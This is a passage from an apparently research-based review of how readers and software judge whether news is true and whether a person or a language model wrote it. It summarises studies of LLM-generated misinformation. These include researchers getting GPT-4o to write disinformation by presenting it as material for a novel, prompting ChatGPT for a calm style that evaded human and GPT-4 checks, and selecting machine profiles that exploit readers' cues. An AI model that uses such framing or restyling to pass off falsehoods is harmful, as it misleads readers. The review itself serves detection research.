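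Two further studies compared judging by detail alone with using a checklist of detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. People using detail alone were right 58.9% of the time, against 54.3% for those using all four cues. When the researchers also told the detail-only group what score should count as truthful, that group was right 66.4% of the time, against 59.1% for the four-cue group.

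This is the best case for a one-cue checklist, but its advantage shrank when other researchers repeated the test. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, ran both versions with 549 people. With an explicit cut-off, detail alone was 67% accurate, against 64.2% for four cues. Without a cut-off, detail alone was 62.4% accurate, slightly worse than the four cues. They count the version with the cut-off as a successful replication, but its Bayes factor was only 1.23, which is barely evidence of any difference. The cut-off may matter more than the number of cues, and neither Facebook's tips nor the LeSiE list has one.

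A larger obstacle to judging news by its detail is that Verschuere and colleagues studied people talking about their own activities, whereas a reporter usually describes events that happened to someone else. A fabricator can also add as many names, dates and places as the story needs, and a headline has little room for detail whether it is true or false. The result shows that untrained people can benefit from following a simple rule, but it doesn't provide a cue that would help them in the same way with news.

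### Checks that leave the page

Source checks avoid the problem of weak wording cues. Kozyreva and colleagues class simple decision aids, which are short rules for judging online content, as "boosts". A boost builds a skill that people can use in other settings, whereas a nudge changes the setting in which they choose, for example through a default privacy option. They favour boosts partly because a general skill should survive changes in technology better than a fix for one website. That holds only if people keep using the skill.

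During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization published a seven-step checklist: assess the source, go beyond the headline, identify the author, check the date, examine the evidence, consider one's own biases and turn to fact-checkers. Heuer and Glassman (2022), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation*, tested it in the United States and Germany on news articles rather than headlines alone. Some participants got the written list, while others got an interactive version that labelled sources as reliable or unreliable, filled in the author and date, and searched fact-checking sites.

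Both versions were associated with better ratings of the articles' reliability in Germany, but not in the United States. Participants in both countries used the advice about the source most and found it the most helpful. They used the fact-checking step less, even when the software did most of it for them. Heuer and Glassman conclude that designers should concentrate on source labels instead of helping readers do their own fact-checks. They acknowledge that the order of the list may have affected these results, since the source came first and fact-checkers last.

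Their conclusion is compatible with Pfänder and Altay's finding that people did no better in studies that displayed the source of each item, because a publisher's name helps only readers who know something about the publisher. The interactive checklist showed participants whether the source was reliable, which is information that untrained readers lack. However, Heuer and Glassman cite research showing that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers tend to assume that the unmarked ones have passed a check.

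Teaching people to look things up themselves has produced the largest gain among these studies. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, a stand-alone online course, during the 2020 US election. The course took about an hour and taught skills such as lateral reading and searching for the origin of an image. The 143 people who took it had an average age of 67 and judged six headlines before the course and six different ones afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 85%, while a comparison group of 238 older adults who took no course went from 55% to 57%.

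Unlike the tips, the course made people more willing to believe true news. Participants correctly accepted 52% of true headlines before the course and 88% afterwards, and correctly rejected 75% of false ones before and 82% afterwards. Their d′ rose from 0.72 to 2.09, a far larger change than any in the table, and c moved from −0.31 to 0.13, so they became less suspicious overall. These changes probably happened because participants had started to check the headlines. They reported researching 4% of them before the course and 71% afterwards, while the comparison group stayed at 2% or 3%.

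Moore and Hancock did not assign people to the course at random, and those who sign up for an hour of training are probably keener than most. To allow for this, they repeated the comparison using only the 80 people in the other group who said they would have liked to take the course, and got similar results. Another concern is that all twelve headlines came from items the fact-checking site Snopes had already examined, so a participant who searched had a good chance of finding a published verdict. The test also came straight after the course, when the lesson was fresh and the survey gave people a reason to use it.

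A study in Swedish schools suggests that the habit of checking news may not last. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 students for three months. Some had attended a workshop on lateral reading, and some had played Bad News, a game in which players spread disinformation to learn its techniques. Each activity took about half an hour and was followed by a class discussion. Three months later, neither group had significantly improved at judging news, and the workshop group did not report using digital checking tools more often.

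Earlier research had found a sizeable benefit a few days after the same workshop (d = 0.65), so fading is a plausible explanation. But the Swedish study could have missed a modest effect. Nygren and Efimova calculated that even their planned sample of 1,000 students would let them detect only effects of about 0.33 or more. The game may not teach discernment in the first place. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found no evidence that it helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

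In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Aslett and colleagues report five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate false articles became more likely to believe them. The effect appeared mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. The researchers attribute it to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that pages supporting the false claim fill the results.

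A void is most likely when a story is new or obscure, or when the reader searches for distinctive words from the story that only its supporters use. Suppose someone invents a report that the mayor took a bribe to cut the library's hours. On the first evening, a search for the headline may find only the original post and three sites that copied it, and a reader who counts these as four sources will be more convinced. A week later, the same search may find a local newspaper's investigation. The participants in Moore and Hancock's study were more like the reader who searches a week later, since Snopes had already examined the headlines they were shown.

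Knowledge matters as well as timing. Nygren and Efimova warn that readers who don't know a subject, or where to find trustworthy information about it, can follow the method correctly and still end up with evidence from poor sources. Fact-checkers who read laterally also judge the publishers of their search results, but the instruction to "look at other reports" leaves that step out. If a search finds only unfamiliar sites repeating the same claim, the reader has learned almost nothing about whether it is true, and the sensible response is to wait.

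## Whether fake-news cues separate true from false in machine-written text

People wrote almost all of the false news in the studies described so far. When a language model writes the text, emotional wording or short words can help readers only if they occur more often in the model's false statements than in its true ones. Few studies test this directly by comparing true and false text from the same model. Most compare a model's falsehoods with falsehoods or true news written by people.

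### Why a model's falsehoods may look like its true statements

The main theory behind wording cues is that a liar's mental effort and guilt affect their wording. A language model generates true and false sentences by the same process. It has no true account to hold back while it invents another, so the theory gives no reason to expect true and false sentences to be worded differently. Schuster and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that people write differently when they try to deceive, but a model's style stays much the same whatever its user intends.

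Researchers tested whether software that judges text by its style could tell true from false machine-written text. When a model had written both the true and the false text, the software scored 71%. When the only falsehoods were two statements with the negation flipped, as when "did" becomes "did not", it scored 53%, barely better than guessing. Yet it scored about 95% at telling machine text from human text, so style was a much better guide to whether a machine wrote the text than to whether the text was true. One person who judged the text unaided reached an F1 of 0.68, while another who could consult outside sources reached 0.84. Two people are too few to prove much, but the gap is consistent with source checks still working on machine-written text.

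Wording cues could still help separate true from false in machine-written text, for two reasons. Emotional and simple wording may be a sign that someone wrote a text to spread, and a user can ask a model for that kind of text. Models also learn from many hoaxes and rumours, so they may imitate the style of those sources when asked for misinformation. In both cases the cue comes from the request, so it should be strongest when someone asks for a rumour, weaker when someone has a model change one fact in a news report, and absent when a model gets a date wrong by accident.

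### The same falsehood from a person and from a model

In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared human-written and machine-written versions of the same claims about COVID-19. They chose 250 typical items from collections of misinformation gathered in 2020 and reduced each to a prompt containing the claim, its purpose and any evidence it offered. They gave each prompt to GPT-3 twice, asking once for a news story and once for a social media post. The results come from davinci-002, the most capable version available to them, which predates ChatGPT and is several generations behind current models.

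GPT-3's versions of false posts and news contained 39% more emotional words than the human versions. The increase was 46% in posts and 27% in news, where neither positive nor negative words rose significantly on their own. Informal language almost disappeared. Words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "else", were 43% more common. In the experiments by Newman and colleagues, such words were among the best signs of an honest account, so a reader who relied on them would trust GPT-3's falsehoods more than the human ones.

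The increase in emotion may be partly due to the human texts. One of them describes a rumour the way a fact-checker would, reporting that people had shared a photo hundreds of times alongside a claim about two Italian doctors who died. GPT-3 turned it into an announcement of the deaths "with great sadness", which is bound to score higher for emotion. Because every text in the comparison contains misinformation, the results can't show whether emotion separates true from false.

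Zhou and colleagues then examined 120 of the pairs, half news and half posts, using questions that two veteran journalists had recommended to the public: who the sources are, what the evidence is, and what else might explain the facts. They counted how many texts in the 60 news pairs had each feature.

| Feature of the false news story | Human version | GPT-3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 40% | 57% |
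| Gives reasons to trust the source | 12% | 38% |
| Cites experts, studies or institutions as evidence | 7% | 32% |
| Gives statistics | 2% | 15% |
| Mentions alternatives or uncertainty | 2% | 23% |

GPT-3's posts differed less from human-written ones. They cited sources about as often (30% against 32% for the human posts), but they mentioned alternatives or uncertainty more often and also made more assertive claims.

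In one example, the human text claims that sunshine and hot drinks neutralise the virus. GPT-3's news version attributes the claim to a University of Southampton study that the human text never mentions. A reader using a checklist to see whether the story cites evidence would count this in its favour. Searching for the study would help the reader much more, because a search would not turn up an invented study.

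Zhou and colleagues conclude that checklist-type guidelines may no longer be sufficient. Their results support this for checklists that only have readers check whether a text has sources, because they recorded what each text claimed about its sources, not whether the sources existed. They did not test what happens when readers look the sources up. Even judged only on what they claimed, 62% of GPT-3's false news stories gave no reason to trust a source. The figure for alternatives and uncertainty is also hard to interpret, because some of the outputs rejected the claim they were meant to spread. One advised readers against a product and told them to see a doctor. Counting such a text as misinformation that admits its limits overstates the problem.

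### What readers catch when the style changes

A more direct test of how much style matters is to keep the kind of claim the same and change how the text presents it. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) had ten untrained crowdworkers label news items as factual or not, going only by their own impressions. Some items were human-written false stories from PolitiFact, and others were versions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had produced from the same collection.

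| Items | Share labelled false |
|---|---|
| False news written by people | 40.7% |
| False news that ChatGPT had paraphrased | 38.4% |
| False news that ChatGPT had rewritten to be convincing, in a "serious, calm and informative" style | 24.2% |
| News that ChatGPT had expanded from a false story's opening sentences | 21.4% |
| News that ChatGPT wrote when asked only for "a piece of news" | 9.6% |

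Paraphrasing made little difference, so machine wording alone did not make the stories much more believable. A one-line instruction in the prompt to be calm and convincing lowered the hit rate by 16 points, apparently because it removed the tone these readers were using as a cue.

The cues did worst on items that were unintentionally false. When ChatGPT was asked for a piece of news but given no facts, it made up names, dates, addresses and quotations. The result looks like an ordinary news report, so readers can catch the errors only by checking the details or already knowing the facts.

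All the listed items were false, so the experiment provides hit rates but no false-alarm rates. It therefore cannot show whether the calm style made readers worse at telling true from false or only less suspicious of everything. If readers wrongly flag 20% of true news, the fall in the hit rate from 40.7% to 24.2% would lower d′ from 0.61 to 0.14. But if a model had also written the true news in the same calm style, readers might flag only 8% of it, and d′ for the rewritten items would be 0.70.

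Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, did include true items. They took ten genuine South African news articles and used GPT-4o to make a false version of each. They told the model that the texts were material for a novel and asked it to suggest disinformation about the article's main figure and work it in without changing the tone or overall length. They then checked that each false version matched the style of its original. Eighty-nine people rated the 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

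The false articles got an average rating of 3.37 and the true ones 3.27. Discernment, measured as the true rating minus the false rating, was slightly below zero. With so few articles and raters, the gap of 0.10 is best read as no discernment, not as evidence that the false articles were more convincing. The result still differs from the clear preference for true news that Pfänder and Altay found across dozens of studies.

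The simplicity cue would not have helped. On the Flesch reading ease scale, which combines sentence length with syllables per word and gives easier texts a higher score, true articles averaged 33.69 and false ones 31.37. The false articles were therefore slightly harder to read, the opposite of what the cue predicts. The difference is equivalent to about two extra words per sentence, which no reader would notice.

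Emotional tone did differ, with an average sentiment score of 16.68 (positive) for true articles and −2.72 for false ones. This happened despite the instruction to keep the tone, probably because disinformation about someone usually accuses them of something. In the terms of the lens model, tone had some validity in these articles, but readers did not benefit from it. Participants from outside South Africa selected emotional language as a reason for 4.8% of their correct judgements and 11.0% of their incorrect ones. They selected writing quality for 22.1% of the correct ones and 26.9% of the incorrect ones. They selected logical coherence and plausibility more often for correct judgements (20.0%) than for incorrect ones (11.7%), although South Africans selected it about equally often for both.

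Local knowledge did not raise discernment much either. Schlippe and colleagues report that South Africans did better than others on true articles and worse on false ones. When the errors are converted back into average ratings, South Africans gave 3.41 to true articles and 3.49 to false ones, while the others gave 2.92 and 3.19. The results differed because South Africans trusted both kinds more, which is a difference in response bias. Expertise may matter more than familiarity with a country. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news, including text from six language models, and found that people who reported more knowledge of the field judged more accurately (r = 0.35).

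In this test, people had written all the true articles and GPT-4o had edited all the false ones, so any difference in style could come from machine editing instead of falsehood. A true report that a newsroom tidied up with GPT-4o might get the same reading-ease score as the fakes.

### Vague references as a possible cue

The best evidence for a wording cue in machine-written text comes from an appendix to *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI systems respond to false notices. The researchers asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, for neutral text and misinformation on the same five topics, then counted phrases from a fixed list of vague expressions, such as "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months". The phrases appeared 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph in the misinformation, depending on the topic and model, and never in the neutral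 text. Words in the misinformation were also shorter, by 0.18 to 1.08 letters on average, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten combinations of model and topic.

This comparison suits the question much better because the same model wrote both kinds of text. It also counts against the view that a model's style is the same whatever its user wants. Vagueness makes sense as a cue because a claim about "many residents" names nobody a critic could contact to check it. It is also the opposite of the detail that Verschuere and colleagues found useful in judging personal accounts. In the altered article that Schlippe and colleagues print as an example, GPT-4o similarly added accusations from "senior government insiders" and unnamed critics.

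Within the experiment, the cue looks very strong. If the phrases are scattered at random, averages of 0.90 and 1.68 mean that between 59% and 81% of the misinformation paragraphs contain at least one. There were roughly 190 neutral texts, and finding no such phrase in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. The likelihood ratio would then be above 30, far higher than for any cue on Choy and Chong's list. (These are new calculations from the published averages.)

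Readers of real news can't expect a ratio that high, because honest journalists use these phrases too. An accurate report on a town library might say that some residents objected to the shorter hours and that visits had fallen in recent months. If 30% of true reports contain at least one phrase from the list, the ratio falls to between 2 and 2.7. Nobody has measured the actual percentage with this list. Kanaan and colleagues compared misinformation only with text from the same two models, both small and from 2024. A phrase list that works well on them might miss the vague expressions a larger model uses.

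Whether the cue marks falsehood is also uncertain. In the main part of the study, Kanaan and colleagues used larger models to produce thousands of misleading narratives. Two people checked 150 of them and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. The texts with the vague phrases came from a separate exercise, and nobody reports checking them, but they may well be similarly accurate. If so, the phrases are a sign that someone asked for slanted text, but they don't show that a claim is untrue. A cue to manipulation may still be more useful to a reader than a cue to machine authorship.

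Zhou and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, since GPT-3 added details to 68% of its texts, including full names and affiliations. But GPT-3's falsehoods were more specific when compared with short human rumours, while the misinformation from Llama and Gemma was vaguer when compared with neutral text from the same models. The prompts also differed, because Zhou and colleagues supplied a specific claim to build on and mentioned any evidence the original rumour cited. Anyone who wants named experts in a false story can ask for them, so a text without vague references is no safer to trust.

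When a text cites "some experts," a reader can reasonably ask which ones. If the text doesn't name them, the reader can't check that part of the claim, and it deserves little weight whether a person or a machine wrote it. This holds even if the phrase turns out not to help separate true stories from false ones.

### AI misinformation on X

Experiments show what a model writes when researchers ask for falsehoods, which may differ from what people post. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each had a Community Note, a user-written correction that appears only when people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. The researchers classed 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-generated because a note mentioned AI content.

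The AI-generated posts were less likely to have a negative tone than the other misleading posts (61% against 72%) and nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment (19% against 10%). More of them were rated low for believability (77% against 62%). After adjusting for content and account type, the AI-generated posts still got 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. A person who treats angry or gloomy wording as the warning sign would therefore miss a larger share of the AI-generated posts than of the others. The data contain only misleading posts, so the number of true posts that person would wrongly flag is unknown.

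These results apply mostly to pictures. Only 12.6% of the AI-generated posts, about 760 in two years, had no image or video. The method probably undercounts AI-written text, because a note can mention AI only if its writer noticed it, and an odd-looking hand in a picture is easier to notice than a paragraph from a chatbot. For the same reason, it leaves out the most convincing material, which may also help explain the low believability. A language model, Gemma 3, rated the posts' tone and believability after being told that every post was misleading. Human coders who compared posts in pairs mostly agreed with its choices.

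### Software that mistakes style for truth

Researchers can test software on thousands of restyled articles, too many for human readers. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had a language model rewrite fake news in the style of CNN and real news in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. They ran 13 fake-news classifiers on the original and rewritten articles from three collections. The table gives F1 before and after rewriting for RoBERTa, a classifier trained to detect fake news, and for two general-purpose models without that training.

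| Classifier | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Labeled Unreliable News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |

RoBERTa's results suggest that it had learned to rely on style. Its largest drop was on Labeled Unreliable News, which Rashkin and colleagues labelled by publisher. A program trained on those labels can learn to recognise a publisher's house style, which rewriting removes. The drop was small on GossipCop, which consists of celebrity news. True celebrity stories often read like a tabloid, so a classifier trained on them is less likely to learn that style as a sign of falsehood.

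The experiment somewhat exaggerates the danger from disguised fake news. Its scores combine false stories restyled to sound like CNN with true stories restyled to sound like the *Enquirer*, and hardly anyone has a motive to produce the latter. The general-purpose models are also old, and newer ones may depend less on surface style. Restyling had little effect on the newer models in Lai's experiment, although Lai did not test whether a sober style helps a false story pass as true.

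Chen and Shu found that GPT-4, like human readers, was worse at spotting false stories when ChatGPT had written them. It identified 48.6% of the human-written false stories from PolitiFact, 34.8% after ChatGPT rewrote them in a serious, calm tone, and 22.0% when ChatGPT expanded them from their opening sentences. It caught only about 4% to 5% of the false celebrity stories from GossipCop in any version.

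By contrast, Lai describes a 2023 study by Su and colleagues in which fake-news detectors flagged false stories from language models more readily than false stories from people. The detectors also labelled true news as fake after a model had paraphrased it. They had apparently learned to treat machine wording as a sign of falsehood, so a high hit rate on machine-written fakes is hard to interpret on its own. Zhou and colleagues tested a COVID-19 classifier that missed 27 of 500 false texts by GPT-3 and two of 500 by people. But the test included no true texts, so a program that flagged everything GPT-3 wrote would have missed none of its false ones. The 27 GPT-3 texts the classifier missed tended to sound official, and 21 of them mentioned an authority such as a government or the World Health Organization.

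Wu and colleagues tried to make a classifier ignore style. They trained their program, SheepDog, on each article in its original form, in a sober rewriting and in a sensational one, and penalized it if its verdicts differed. They also trained it on a language model's explanations of why the fake articles were fake. SheepDog held up better than other classifiers when the researchers restyled the test articles. However, one of the signs of fake news it learns to detect is a lack of credible sources, and GPT-3 was already supplying credible-sounding sources in 2022.

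*Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) argues that recognising machine-written text is no longer an adequate way to find fake news, because honest news producers now use language models too. Instead, it looks for traces that a request for fake news leaves in the probabilities with which a model chooses its words. This is similar in principle to counting vague references, but the traces are statistical and readers can't see them.

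## The signs readers take for machine writing and how often they are right

Style is a poor guide to whether machine-written text is true, but it can be a good guide to whether a machine wrote it, as Schuster and colleagues found with software. Readers may therefore have better cues for judging who or what wrote a text than for judging whether it is true. However, they may not notice those cues, and some cues they do use mean the opposite when the question is authorship. Fake-news checklists treat emotional wording as a warning sign, whereas many people take warmth in a text as a sign that a person wrote it.

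### Six experiments with online profiles

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read online profiles and judged whether AI had written them. The profiles introduced Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com. In the three main experiments, half of the profiles came from real users and half from a language model, GPT-2 for the hosts and GPT-3 for the other two groups. The researchers first trained each model further on 29,000 to 60,000 real profiles from the same site. The profiles were at most 90 words long, and participants typically spent about 14 seconds on each.

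Participants were right 51.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who could earn a bonus for getting three-quarters of the profiles right scored 51.6%, and those who could not scored 51.4%. Telling people after every answer whether they were right also made no real difference (51.2% against 50.3%).

People who guess at random should not agree with one another more than chance predicts, but these participants did. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. In a 2022 preprint of the same paper, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) calculated that this much agreement would have produced an accuracy of 62% to 66% if valid cues had caused it. The published version leaves the figure out, but a simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose that readers agree only because they all respond to a cue that marks machine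 text. They then flag each machine-written profile with probability ½ + x and each human one with probability ½ − x. Kappa in this case is 4x², so

accuracy = ½ + ½√κ

The preprint gives a more exact kappa of 0.067. If that agreement had come entirely from recognizing who wrote each profile, accuracy would have been 63%. It was actually 51.7%, only 1.7 percentage points above chance, which accounts for about 2% of the agreement. The rest was unrelated to who had written the profile.

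### Shared cues that pointed the wrong way

Halfway through the task, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their verdicts. In a sample of the answers, 40% mentioned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Participants took stories about family and life experience, the word "I" and a warm tone as signs of a human author. Some blamed spelling and grammar mistakes on a poor program, and others blamed them on human error.

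Because such explanations can be unreliable, Jakesch and colleagues also measured the cues directly. They computed features of each profile, such as its share of long words, and had 1,300 other people mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted one statistical model to the participants' verdicts and another to the true source of each profile. In lens-model terms, the first measures how much weight readers gave each cue, and the second measures the cue's validity, or how well it indicated the true source. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that profiles with more of the cue were more likely to be judged machine-written (first model) or to actually be machine-written (second model).

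| Cue | Odds ratio, judged AI | Odds ratio, actually AI | Readers' use of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 | Right direction |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 | Right direction |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Right direction |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 | Wrong direction |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Wrong direction |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Wrong direction |
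| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Wrong direction |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | No significant link with source |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | No significant link with source |
| Length | 0.90 | 1.08 | No significant link with source |

Readers gave more weight to words about family than to repetition, although repetition was the best sign of machine authorship in the table and words about family were useless as a sign. They also took rare word pairs as a slight sign of machine authorship, when these were a fairly strong sign of a human author.

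Readers also missed a useful cue, lexical diversity, which is the share of distinct words in a text. In the preprint's supplement, machine-written profiles were less diverse (a correlation of −0.20 with machine authorship), but diversity had almost no relation to readers' verdicts (−0.02). By the formula used earlier for wording cues on PolitiFact, a correlation of size 0.20 corresponds to a d of about 0.41 and a best possible accuracy of 58%.

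People judging these profiles had somewhat better signs available than Hartwig and Bond's lie-catchers did, but they used others. The lie-catchers mostly used the right signs, but those signs were weak. Jakesch and colleagues calculated that judging the profiles by nonsense and repetition alone would have been 58.8% accurate. That is a slightly high target for one reader, because it pools two or three people's opinions of each profile. Even so, using cues better would have raised accuracy by several points, more than money or feedback did.

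First-person pronouns and family words were probably useless as cues because of how the researchers made the profiles. A model trained on thousands of real hosts' profiles will mention family about as often as the hosts do. Chatbots without such training write differently. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that AI output typically has fewer first-person pronouns than human writing and often avoids contractions. A reader who trusts "I" and "don't" may therefore do better with ordinary chatbot text than with these profiles. Readers' habits did not fit the models in these experiments, but they may fit others.

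### How machine text came to seem more human than human text

If readers agree on what sounds human, a program can learn to predict their judgments. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict participants' verdicts from the text of a profile. It was right only about 58% of the time, but that was accurate enough to use for selecting profiles. They generated a large number of new profiles with the original language models, kept the fifth that the software rated most likely to pass as human, and drew 100 of these at random for each of three further experiments.

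New participants judged 65.7% of the selected machine-written profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary machine-written profiles and 51.7% of real ones. They therefore flagged 48.3% of the real profiles as machine-written but only 34.3% of the selected ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.36 and means they would have been right more often if they had reversed every answer. For freelancers' profiles, where the researchers combined two kinds of prediction software, participants judged 71% of the selected profiles to be human.

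One selected freelancer profile begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and then praises Iowa. It has a few clumsy phrases and says almost nothing about the writer's work. The same model produced this profile and the ordinary ones, so the gain came entirely from choosing text that matched readers' expectations. Hancock, quoted by Stanford HAI, worries that developers can tune a model's language to exploit "the kind of assumptions that humans have".

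The researchers call this result "more human than human", but they selected the machine-written profiles for seeming human and took the real ones at random. The most human-seeming fifth of the real profiles might have done just as well. The experiment does show that a machine can exploit readers' shared cues, and the same cues appear in research on other kinds of text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) draws on earlier studies to list the cues evaluators rely on, and notes that personal feelings and anecdotes can lead people to mistake machine text for human writing.

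### What later studies find

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The studies gave 34 estimates of accuracy, 24 of them for text. Only two of the text estimates were clearly above chance, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals lay wholly above 50%. In a study by Szabó and colleagues, 576 Hungarian-speaking readers correctly judged whether a person or AI had written narrative texts 66% of the time. In a study by Kober and colleagues, participants who knew that their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time. All three voice estimates and three of the seven image estimates were also clearly above chance.

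The text result looks worse than it is. Because the studies differed so much, Ramos did not pool them and instead counted how many were clearly above chance on their own. Seven of the 21 text studies had fewer than ten raters, so they were unlikely to pass that test. Ramos also computed each interval from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each rater judged. Goodman and colleagues had two raters, who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. By Ramos's method, their interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the result does not count as better than chance. Using only the number of raters makes the intervals too wide, although treating every judgement as independent would make them too narrow, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

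Ramos also searched only one database, Scopus, which may miss recent computer science papers and preprints, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. The review's average accuracy, weighted by sample size, is more informative than the count. It was 58% for essays, manuscripts and application statements. Readers probably have a small ability to recognise machine text, but most of these studies were too small to confirm it.

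A larger experiment produced nearly the same figure. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. About 59% of the 7,943 judgements that passed quality screening were correct. Participants leaned slightly towards calling texts human. They tended to associate monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but their verdicts were not much more accurate when they chose such descriptions to justify them.

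Loth and colleagues found no sign of even this much ability with news. Their participants rated, on separate scales, whether a person or a machine had written each text and whether it was legitimate or fake. Authorship ratings barely differed between human and machine text (d = 0.04, p = 0.38) and did not differ significantly among six models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. Response bias varied widely, from participants who distrusted nearly everything to those who trusted nearly everything.

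This result is weaker than the 2,318 judgements suggest, because about 98% of the texts were machine-made. If human texts received their proportional share, they account for only about 46 judgements. The published d also seems to come from a formula that assumes two groups of equal size. With groups this unequal, the same test statistic implies a d of about 0.13, and values from −0.16 to 0.42 are compatible with it. The upper end corresponds to an accuracy of about 58%. These figures are new calculations from the published statistics. The study therefore rules out a strong ability to recognise machine-written news but not a weak one.

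The general public has done somewhat better in an online quiz. Visitors to Lancaster University's *Text editions* see 15 positive hotel reviews, drawn at random from a bank of 400, and judge whether a person or AI wrote each one. By 20 July 2026, the average across 7,066 scored responses was 9.71 out of 15 (64.8%), up from 60.7% across 589 responses in February.

The rise does not show that people are learning. Most of the new responses came after a *Guardian* article about AI and language, which opened with a short version of the quiz. Those who joined after February averaged about 65%, but they were probably more interested in the subject than most people, and many had already had a little practice. The variance in scores was 5.0, against the 3.4 expected from luck alone, so either some visitors are noticeably better than others or some sets are easier.

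Other readers have done far better than any of these groups. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) tested the upper limit of human accuracy, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across nine languages and nine subject areas. The main differences they could use to tell human from machine text were in concreteness, cultural nuance and variety. People who often use chatbots for writing also do very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority verdict of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

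Machine-written text contains evidence of its origin that software can detect. Two automatic tools were 88% accurate on texts that Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants classified correctly 59% of the time. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading language models rarely mistook fully human documents for AI, and more capable models were better at identifying who had supplied both the prose and the ideas (r = 0.94). People may be unable to see some of the signals these programs use. But the 19 annotators' results suggest that a good share are visible to someone who knows what to look for, so untrained readers don't score low simply because machine text has become indistinguishable from human text.

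### Why the results differ

Part of the spread in accuracy comes from how the text was generated. Jakesch and colleagues fine-tuned their models to imitate a particular website, while Lancaster University's researchers used ordinary instructions, from a bare request for a positive review to one that asked for specific details and typing errors. Default chatbot prose is probably easier to recognise than a close imitation. Kalashnikova and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on which model had written the text. Loth and colleagues found no such difference, but accuracy was so close to chance that there was little room for one.

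Genre matters too. In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, people found structured and factual formats easier than complex genres. Topic can also matter within a genre. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people to judge who had written advice about diabetes and back pain. They found little evidence that people could tell, whether or not they had lived with the condition, but results differed consistently between the two conditions, and the cues people described using were more often misleading for diabetes. Genre does not explain everything, though. In a study by Fröhnel and colleagues that Ramos includes, 151 consumers got only 53.2% of restaurant reviews right, well below Lancaster's figure for hotel reviews.

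Jakesch and colleagues found no link between length and accuracy among profiles of roughly 30 to 90 words. The 20 surgeons in Ramos's review who judged much longer texts, manuscripts of about 2,500 words, were still right only 54% of the time. Longer texts give readers more evidence in principle, but the extra text helps only readers who look for valid cues, not those who count mentions of family.

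The form of the question also changes the score. If readers see a human text and a machine text side by side and have to pick the machine's, they can compare the two, and a general leaning towards suspicion no longer matters. Under the signal detection model, with no response bias in the single-text task, the two accuracies are

single text: Φ(d′/2)  pair: Φ(d′/√2)

The table converts three results on this basis. The last column is a prediction, not something the researchers measured.

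| Test | Material | Accuracy, single texts | d′ | Predicted accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Online profiles, fine-tuned models | 51.7% | 0.09 | 52% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Ten genres, several models | 59% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Lancaster University | Hotel reviews, instructed models | 64.8% | 0.76 | 70% |

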